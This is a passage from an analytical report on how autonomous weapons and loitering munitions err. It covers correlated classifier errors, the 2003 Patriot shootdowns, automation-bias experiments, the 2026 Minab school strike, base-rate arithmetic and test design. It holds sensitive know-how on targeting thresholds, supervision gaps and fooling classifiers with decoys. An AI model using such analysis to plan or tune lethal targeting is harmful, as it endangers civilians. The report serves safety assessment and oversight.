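Some shared errors come from the images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model tested misclassified the same 823 pictures of skin, where chance would have produced between 0 and about 3. The chance figure assumes all the pictures are equally hard. Some were probably hard for any observer, and using different software would not change that.

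People with the same training also share errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists on the same pictures. Within each group, members were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and this pattern was stronger among the dermatologists. That counts against Scharre's view that human variety protects against mass error, at least when everyone is judging the same picture.

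Programs written separately can also share faults, whether people or AI write them. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

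Ron and colleagues still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131 by grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419. Voting removed errors that only one program in a trio made, but not those that two made together.

As software improves, its errors may become more correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. This may not hold for small image classifiers, but it would matter if it did. Halving each munition's error rate to 1 per cent while doubling ρ to 0.6 would halve the average number of wrong strikes in the salvo but reduce the standard deviation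 only from 7.8 to 7.7.

### Normal accidents

Better engineering can remove known faults, but some theorists doubt that it can remove every fault. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems will eventually have what he called "normal accidents" if they are both complex (their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw) and tightly coupled (one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in). He reasoned that designers can't check every combination of small faults in such a system, and that given enough use, some combination will cause an accident.

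His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. The backup pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck valve.

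Scharre applies the theory to the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March it classified a British Tornado as a missile, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. On 2 April interference probably created a false missile track on a Patriot's screen. The crew brought the battery to readiness without realising that it would then fire by itself in its current mode, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

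Those were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, but the 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre points out that even one error in 10,000 encounters would then mean hundreds of friendly aircraft shot down. Likewise, an error rate that seems safe for one munition passing one lorry can be too high for a salvo that passes thousands.

The theory fits some loitering munitions better than others. Harpy has few parts that could interact unexpectedly, and Scharre accepts that armies may be able to manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons in limited settings. A munition that combines a camera, a classifier, a tracker and navigation by terrain images is much more complex. It is also tightly coupled once it loses its link to the operator, because nobody can intervene between a false alarm and the strike.

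When separate munitions in a salvo fail together, their failures share a cause. One munition's error doesn't cause the next one's, so the failures don't cascade as they did at Three Mile Island. A cascade becomes possible if the munitions exchange data, because one of them could then pass a false target to the others.

Perrow doesn't estimate how often accidents will happen, which weakens his argument. Any event with a probability above zero becomes likely with enough repetition, and a planner needs to know whether "enough" means a week or a century. Scharre gives an example of good practice reducing the rate. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme. As of 2003, it had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that many countries could hold all their autonomous weapons to the same standard.

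### Safeguards outside the munition

Lewis argues that people who fear autonomous weapons often overlook the other safeguards in the larger process of using them. Before using a weapon, armies gather intelligence, choose the area, check where friendly units are and test the equipment, so a classifier's error causes harm only if none of these steps prevents it. He thinks the problems people commonly raise pose little real risk to civilians and friendly forces. But he warns that armies tend to concentrate on developing a capability and neglect what they need to use it safely.

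No published account appears to describe a mass failure of loitering munitions, so the public record gives no reason to think he is wrong. But the record is thin. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about autonomous use. There may also have been few large autonomous salvos that could fail.

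The larger process helps less if its safeguards fail for the same reason as the munition. Suppose the 100 munitions fully share a fault, so that there is a 2 per cent chance of 100 wrong strikes, and a separate check stops nine in ten such failures. The check reduces that chance to 0.2 per cent. But if the condition that causes the classifier to err also makes the check fail, the chance stays at 2 per cent.

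Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a seawall and backup generators. In 2011 one earthquake cut the plant off from the electrical grid and caused a tsunami that went over the wall and disabled 12 of the 13 generators.

The safeguards around a munition can fail from the same cause as the munition itself. Testers who take their images from the same collection as the engineers will miss the faults that collection causes. A planner and a munition may both rely on a map that leaves out a new refugee camp. Jamming may lead an army to want munitions that choose their own targets, and it also cuts the link a supervisor would use to stop them. Scharre adds that a hacker who gets into a weapon's software might both cause wrong strikes and block the command to abort.

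A safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the target avoids some of these problems. If munitions are confined to an area with no friendly troops, they won't hit friendly troops even if the classifier labels every vehicle wrongly. This still requires accurate navigation and correct reports of where the troops are, and the pilots at Nasiriyah had no such report.

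## What human supervision catches and what it misses

The safeguard people propose most often for autonomous weapons is a person who can stop them. In 2018, after four years of UN meetings on these weapons, CNA noted a widespread belief that human control was the cure for their risks, particularly control over the trigger pull. But a supervisor prevents an unintended engagement only by noticing the error and then stopping the attack in time:

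chance of an unintended engagement = *p* × (1 − *d* × *a*)

Here *p* is the chance that the weapon starts an attack it shouldn't, *d* is the chance that the supervisor notices, and *a* is the chance that a supervisor who has noticed can still stop it. If *p* is 2 per cent and *d* and *a* are both 0.9, the chance that a mistaken attack goes ahead is about 0.4 per cent. If jamming has cut the link, *a* is 0 and that chance stays at 2 per cent, however alert the supervisor is. The value of *d* is harder to estimate. Much of the evidence comes from air defence, where people have supervised automated weapons for decades.

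### Three arrangements

*Patriot Wars*, by the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), describes people as "in the loop" when they make all or most of the decisions, and "on the loop" when they monitor a system and intervene if necessary. If no one can intervene, humans are out of the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction".

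| | A person approves each attack | A person watches and can stop it | No one can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The object the software proposes, usually with its label | The same, often beside video from other munitions | Maps and intelligence before launch, but never the object |
| How long they have | As long as the munition can circle and the target stays put | Seconds to a few minutes | Hours or days, all before launch |
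| If the person does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |
| Errors they could detect | A visibly wrong label, bystanders in the open, a surrender, a lorry they know to be a farmer's | The same if they are quick, and a tracker that jumps to another vehicle | A badly chosen category, area or time limit |

A supervisor who only watches can have very little time, at most about 120 seconds in the ALMA demonstration and perhaps 20 in Ukraine's tests of target-lock software. If one supervisor watches ten munitions that all begin their approach within the same two minutes, the supervisor has an average of 12 seconds for each.

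Approval gives the person more time, but it also makes the weapon miss more targets, because both the software and the person must now identify an object as a target before an attack. Suppose the software wrongly labels 100 of 1,000 harmless objects as targets, a person looking at the same pictures also gets 100 wrong, and they share 40 of these errors, roughly the overlap between people and the better models in the image experiments described earlier. Approval then cuts false alarms from 100 to 40. If the figures are the same for 1,000 real targets, the number missed rises from 100 to 160.

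This calculation assumes that the person judges the picture as if the software had not labelled it. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that operators keep the authority to decide but that the way the system ranks and frames information narrows their judgement. An approver who sees only what the software has selected also can't notice a howitzer it missed in the next field.

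### The Tornado

The Patriot air-defence system can work under either of the first two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its software followed rules that engineers had written, so its mistakes are poor evidence about trained classifiers, though much better evidence about the people supervising a machine.

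The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first of the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003. It dates the shootdown to 2348 on 22 March, or 0248 the next morning in Kuwait, whereas Scharre's account gives 24 March. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

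The first failure was in the classification rule. Patriot identified hostile missiles by how they flew and by other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat in Iraq.

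The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should still have saved the aircraft. A battery sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado replied to any signal during its mission. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had found the aircraft's IFF working before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board says only that the missing codes made the accident more likely. They would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

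The crew also knew too little about the surrounding airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that if they had known more about the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own target.

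The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

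People decided to fire in this case, but their involvement did not prevent the error. They saw a symbol showing the software's interpretation, with no picture of the aircraft. The missing IFF reply may have looked like confirmation that the symbol was right, but the software's label was already partly based on it, so an operator who relied on both was counting the same evidence twice.

### The F/A-18

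After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

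The official summary differs somewhat from this account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the aircraft for a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. In a third account, from a CNA report quoted by Brookings, the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

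The order to launch in Central Command's summary may be the order to make launchers ready. The accounts of the radar track are harder to reconcile, because one has it following the aircraft and the other has it following nothing. The summary also does not explain why the operators were fooled. Hawley's technical account deserves weight because he worked on the Army's later study of human factors in these incidents, but he is recalling events from more than a decade earlier. The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if somebody senior rejected the recommendation.

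In every version, several people could have stopped the attack, but none of them had information that contradicted the system. Like the machine-gunners in Ramos's platoon, the second battery did not provide independent confirmation if it had already heard the first battery's report.

### Four thousand friendly aircraft to each missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board describes as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

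Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, killed friendly aircrew. The system sounds more reliable when the same errors are measured against the 41,000 sorties flown, at about one shootdown per 20,000. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements, and trusting the system would have looked sensible. How far a supervisor should believe an alarm depends on how many real targets there are, and a crew can't see that on the screen. A loitering munition searching for two howitzers in a district with thousands of farm vehicles has a similar problem.

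The board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Information sharing between air-defence systems was another weakness, and a battery could be "very much alone". In the same weeks, people also misjudged targets when Patriot's software was not involved. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

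The board recommended more operator control. The Army added satellite radio links at battalion level and software to classify objects better. Brookings reports that the Army's manual now allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews may choose either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic mode.

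This change applies only to what the system labels as an aircraft, but the system had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the batteries that fired at the F/A-18 believed they were engaging a ballistic missile. Under the new rule, crews could still have engaged both aircraft in automatic mode. The better links and classification software address the actual errors more directly, as did a restriction the Air Force imposed after the second shootdown. According to Hawley, Patriot could no longer fire without the Air Force's specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission.

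### Why people monitor automation poorly

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the shootdowns did not surprise him. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude there was little to confuse with a warhead, and in a nuclear war people would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. After it appeared to do well in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on automatic mode, cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

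Hawley attributes the monitoring problem mainly to how automation changes the operator's job. An operator who controls a system by hand constantly handles information and knows roughly what is going on. Once the machine takes over, the operator has little to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Staying alert for something that almost never happens is tiring, and people can't keep it up for long. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

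When the system may be making an error, the operator has to work out what it is doing before deciding whether it is wrong. Research on automation has found that people supervising a system are slower to notice an abnormal situation and slower to take back control. Over time they also lose the skills they would need to intervene, because they rarely practise them. Each day without an error makes another check seem less necessary, although almost everyone supervising a system that is wrong once in 20,000 cases will see a long run of days without an error.

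Training can make this worse. Patriot crews practised fixed drills, which Hawley says left them as unable as the software to cope with unusual situations. He thinks a supervisor needs more expertise than someone operating the weapon by hand, because the supervisor has to intervene in the cases the designers did not foresee. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

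Hawley had described most of this in a 1992 working paper. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. He writes that specialists in his field can foresee the kinds of error people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

These findings may not apply directly to loitering munitions. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them, whereas the supervisor of a loitering munition is usually far from the target and may be able to let the munition circle. The supervisor also sees video rather than a symbol. Inquiries into shootdowns don't cover the cases in which crews rejected a false track, so they can't be used to estimate *d*. Hawley himself favours automatic operation in some settings, such as an attack with too many missiles for human operators to keep up with.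 He reported in 2017 that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Experiments can isolate it better than inquiries can, because the researchers know the right answer and control the machine's advice.

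*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a great deal. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

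If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course on AI could increase their trust in the software. But the sample represented the general public, and the participants had no lives at stake and no experience with that particular system. Someone can also know about AI in general without knowing that a particular munition misidentifies tractors as tanks in snow.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 people in total carried out a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. About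 70 per cent of their first decisions were correct, compared with only about half of their final ones.

Random advice is a severe test, since no army would buy software that guesses. Deferring to a good classifier can be reasonable. If the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 images and the supervisor, working alone, would make 100, then always deferring results in 80 fewer errors than always following their own judgement. Supervision improves on the software only if the person overrules it selectively, in cases where they have information the software lacks. Holbrook's participants had no way to tell good advice from bad, and a supervisor who sees only a label and a score may be in the same position.

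More time to decide is at best a partial remedy. ARI argues that rushed decisions turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough for an operator to see that the system has mistaken a tree for a tank. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and still confirmed the system's error, because nothing they could check contradicted it.

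### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Officials told Bloomberg that 123 children had died, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. The case is relevant here because software helped prepare the decision to strike, although people authorised the target and a Tomahawk is not a loitering munition.

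The error fairly clearly began with outdated US records. The school had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it was walled off from the compound at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). US databases kept listing the site as military. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

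The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and to generate and rank targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to Hindustan Times, officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to review targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

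According to these accounts, people let the record go out of date, set the pace and made the final decision, while the software passed on the old record. The reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also unclear how much Maven's recommendation influenced anyone, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October 2026. The accounts come from officials, some of whom may have had reasons to blame the software or their colleagues.

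If the officials are right about what staff expected, this was a less familiar form of automation bias than accepting a wrong label. People seem to have assumed that the machine was doing a check that nobody had assigned to it. The playground and the separate entrances were visible from above, so a person comparing a recent image with the record could have found the error without special skill.

### What supervision removes, leaves and adds

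Supervision is most useful when an error looks wrong to a person and there is time to act. A supervisor with a working link could stop a munition that has labelled a tree as a vehicle, or whose tracker has jumped from a lorry to a bus. A supervisor who knows which lorry belongs to a farmer can correct an error that no image would reveal. Someone watching a salvo can also hold back the munitions that have not launched.

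Human supervision does little to prevent errors when the same thing misleads both the supervisor and the weapon, such as a decoy good enough to fool people, an outdated record, or a false report of where friendly troops are. It also fails when the person who notices an error can't reach the person who can act. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as a cruise missile. Word of the mistake spread through the command channels while the ship could still fire.

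Supervision also introduces errors of its own. A supervisor can reject a real target or misunderstand what a command will make the machine do. According to Hawley, the standby rule that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown was meant to give people a second look, but it also allowed an order to get ready to work as an order to fire.

Commanders may also take more risks because they believe somebody is watching. Suppose a supervisor stops half of a munition's wrong attacks, and the commander therefore lets it search an area twice as large. If it passes twice as many harmless vehicles there, the expected number of wrong attacks is the same as in the original area with no supervisor.

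## Estimating error rates before use

The share of a munition's strikes that will be wrong depends on its classifier's accuracy and on how many targets and other vehicles it flies over, so accuracy on test images is not enough to determine that share. In most places, the other vehicles far outnumber the targets.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an area contains 2,000 vehicles, 10 of them valid targets. The classifier flags 90 per cent of the targets and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the other vehicles. That gives 9 correct alerts and about 20 false ones (1 per cent of 1,990), so

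share of alerts that are correct = 9 ÷ (9 + 19.9) = 0.31

More than two in three alerts are false, although the classifier is wrong about only one harmless vehicle in a hundred. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent that still found 90 per cent of the targets would produce about 2 false alerts, and 82 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

A test set can hide this problem because engineers choose how many targets to put in it. In a test with 1,000 targets and 1,000 other vehicles, the first classifier would raise 900 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. In the area described above, the classifier labels about 1,979 of the 2,000 vehicles correctly, or 99.0 per cent, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.5 per cent.

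The classifier's scores are misleading for the same reason. Suppose engineers calibrated them on the balanced test set, so that nine in ten objects scoring 0.9 were targets, or odds of 9 to 1. The search area has 199 other vehicles for every target, so the odds for an object with the same score fall to 9 to 199, a chance of about 4 per cent. Patriot crews in 2003 faced a similar imbalance between friendly aircraft and missiles.

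To estimate the error rate, a planner needs the weapon's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, the number of targets in the area, and the number of other vehicles there. A manufacturer can measure the first two, but only someone who knows the area can estimate the last two.

### Search area, loiter time and threshold

Searching a smaller area increases the share of alerts that are correct, provided the targets are still inside it. If intelligence places all 10 targets in a district with 400 vehicles, the first classifier raises about 4 false alerts, and 70 per cent of its alerts are correct. If the area grows to 4,000 vehicles but still contains only those 10 targets, the classifier raises about 40 false alerts, and only 18 per cent of its alerts are correct.

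These figures hold only if the targets are in the area. If they left before launch, any strike will be wrong, and a longer flight makes one more likely. Suppose the munition examines 200 new vehicles an hour with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm after *k* vehicles is 1 − 0.999^*k*, which is 18 per cent after one hour and 83 per cent after nine. Extra loiter time is therefore most useful when planners are sure that the targets are in the area but don't know exactly where.

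Loiter time also lets the camera take more pictures of each vehicle. If one picture scoring above the threshold is enough for an attack, ten independent pictures raise the false-alarm rate per vehicle from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Designers can require several pictures to score above the threshold, but this helps less than it seems, because pictures taken moments apart tend to produce the same error. Testers should therefore report false alarms per vehicle passed, not per picture.

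The table shows how missed targets increase as the threshold rises from the first row to the last, in the area with 2,000 vehicles. It assumes that the scores of targets and the scores of other vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Targets found, out of 10 | Targets missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 9% |
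| 1% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 78% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 96% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 78 per cent of alerts are correct. This is lower than the 82 per cent calculated earlier because the higher threshold also makes the classifier miss two of the nine targets it found before. Cutting false alarms tenfold again means missing more than half of the targets. The missed targets can keep firing, and the commander may respond by sending more munitions, which examine more vehicles.

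The US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), accepts this trade-off. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states explicitly that this does not mean never attacking. The definition gives no figure for "acceptable".

A commander can set the threshold for attacking by deciding how many missed targets are as bad as one wrong strike. A commander who considers a wrong strike ten times as bad as a missed target should attack an object only if the chance that it is a target exceeds 10 in 11, or 91 per cent. Engineers can measure how many targets the weapon would miss at each threshold, but they have no special authority to decide whether ten is the right number.

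### How many trials a claim needs

A low error rate takes a great many trials to demonstrate. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

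Only trials that show the classifier something other than a target can measure its false-alarm rate, so successful attacks on tanks provide no evidence about it. The number of trials required also grows quickly for a munition that will pass many vehicles. To expect only one false alert across ten areas of 2,000 vehicles each, a commander needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000, which takes 60,000 trials without a false alarm to demonstrate.

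The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 pictures of harmless vehicles, 100 from each of 30 flights. Pictures from one flight share the same light, ground and weather, so their errors will be correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the pictures are equivalent to roughly 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 98 independent trials. If the system makes no errors, testers can then claim an error rate below about 3 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent trials would support.

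Even 3,000 independent trials are evidence only about the conditions in which testers ran them. The formula applies only if each trial is a random draw from the situations the munition will meet, and a test held entirely in summer gives no evidence about snow. If 150 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow and none produced an error, the upper bound on the error rate in snow is 3/150, or 2 per cent.

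The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that can affect a system, such as cloud, sun angle, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and the enemy's actions. It estimates that these could easily form billions to trillions of combinations. Even four seasons, six terrains, five kinds of weather, four times of day and three viewing angles make 1,440 combinations, and 3,000 error-free trials of each would total more than four million.

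The guidebook therefore recommends spreading trials across conditions instead of repeating one condition. Testers can fly in snow at one angle and in rain at another, then estimate the effect of each factor from the whole set. This works if the effects of snow and a steep angle are roughly additive, but it can miss classifier failures that happen only when the two occur together.

A short demonstration in Ukraine shows how much one condition can matter. The Kyiv Independent watched the D4, a cheap attack drone, use its camera and on-board AI to look for a car that another drone had photographed. Light rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the car. If testers recorded only whether the drone found its target, this flight would count as a success. If they also recorded rain and flight time, planners could see that the drone might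 spend 20 minutes off course in light rain.

### Designing tests for machine errors

Testers must first decide which images to withhold from the engineers. The Department of Defense recommends three separate sets: one to train the classifier, one to adjust its settings and one to test it. The confidence threshold is one of the settings to adjust with the second set. An engineer who picks it after seeing the test results can choose the value that happened to work best on the test images, and the error rate will look lower than it is.

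Testers can measure how a network performs on unfamiliar terrain by holding out whole places and seasons from the training data. If the engineers train on two valleys in summer and autumn, the testers use a third valley in winter. Holding out individual images is not enough if they come from the same flights as the training images. A random split of Shaya's images would not have revealed how badly the network did on unfamiliar terrain.

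Testers also need to break down the results by type of vehicle, because an average false-alarm rate can hide one type that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,990 harmless vehicles are tractors with long trailers. The classifier flags 20 per cent of these and 0.5 per cent of the rest, so the average is still about 1 per cent. At harvest time, 300 of the 1,990 vehicles in the same area might be such tractors. False alerts would then rise from 20 to about 68, and only 12 per cent of all alerts would be correct. Planners need the breakdown to see why they should avoid using the munition during the harvest.

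The tests should include objects absent from the training images, particularly local ones such as irrigation machines, market stalls and wrecks. No list will be complete, but testers can learn whether the classifier tends to give unfamiliar objects low confidence scores or misclassify them with high confidence. They can also check how it behaves when a sensor fails mid-flight.

Testing whether the system can be deceived requires a separate team that tries to fool it. Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators were finding it harder to predict how a system would perform against an adaptive adversary. The 3/*n* bound does not apply here because an opponent does not choose scenes at random. Finding a decoy that works reveals a weakness without measuring how often the system will err, but that decoy can matter more than thousands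 of error-free trials.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that the ministry lists the ability to distinguish decoys as an advantage of its mid-range drones. To judge this claim, a buyer would need to know how many decoys the drones attacked, how many real vehicles they skipped, and whether the people who built the decoys knew how the software worked.

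For a fair comparison, human operators should see the same scenes as the classifier, in the same video and for the same length of time. The Department of Defense recommends human performance as a baseline for autonomous systems, but cautions that suitable standards may not exist for every task. A second round could add the radio reports and intelligence operators would have on a real mission, which might help them or, as in Kabul, mislead them. If testers record the answer to each scene, not just the totals, they can also calculate how many errors people and the classifier share, and so estimate how many of the classifier's errors a supervisor might catch.

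This comparison also requires many scenes. If operators wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless vehicles and the classifier 1 per cent, testers need roughly 2,300 independent scenes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 200 scenes, they would expect four errors from the operators and two from the classifier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Testers can do most of this work without expending a munition, by running recorded video through the classifier or fitting the munition's camera and computer to a reusable drone. But they still have to fly complete missions, because the tracker, navigation and abort rules can fail even when the classifier is right.

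Some faults can be found before any flight. The guidebook describes a team that examined a plan to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The plan had already passed the mandatory safety processes. The team went through the commands that people and software could give, and asked what would happen if each came too early, too late or not at all. It found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. One finding was that the handover between person and software was sometimes ambiguous.

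A software update can change any of the classifier's answers, so earlier results are not direct evidence about the new version. The Department of Defense directive requires further testing after changes, to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. An army that updates its munitions every week can replay the same 60,000 recorded scenes at little cost. But engineers who see the results every week will gradually fit the classifier to those scenes, so testers need a supply of recordings that the engineers have never seen.

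### What armies disclose

Armies appear to publish more about how they test these systems than about how often the systems err. The most specific recent results come from Ukraine's trials of target-lock software in September 2026. According to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly two kilometres and hit a moving vehicle, and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

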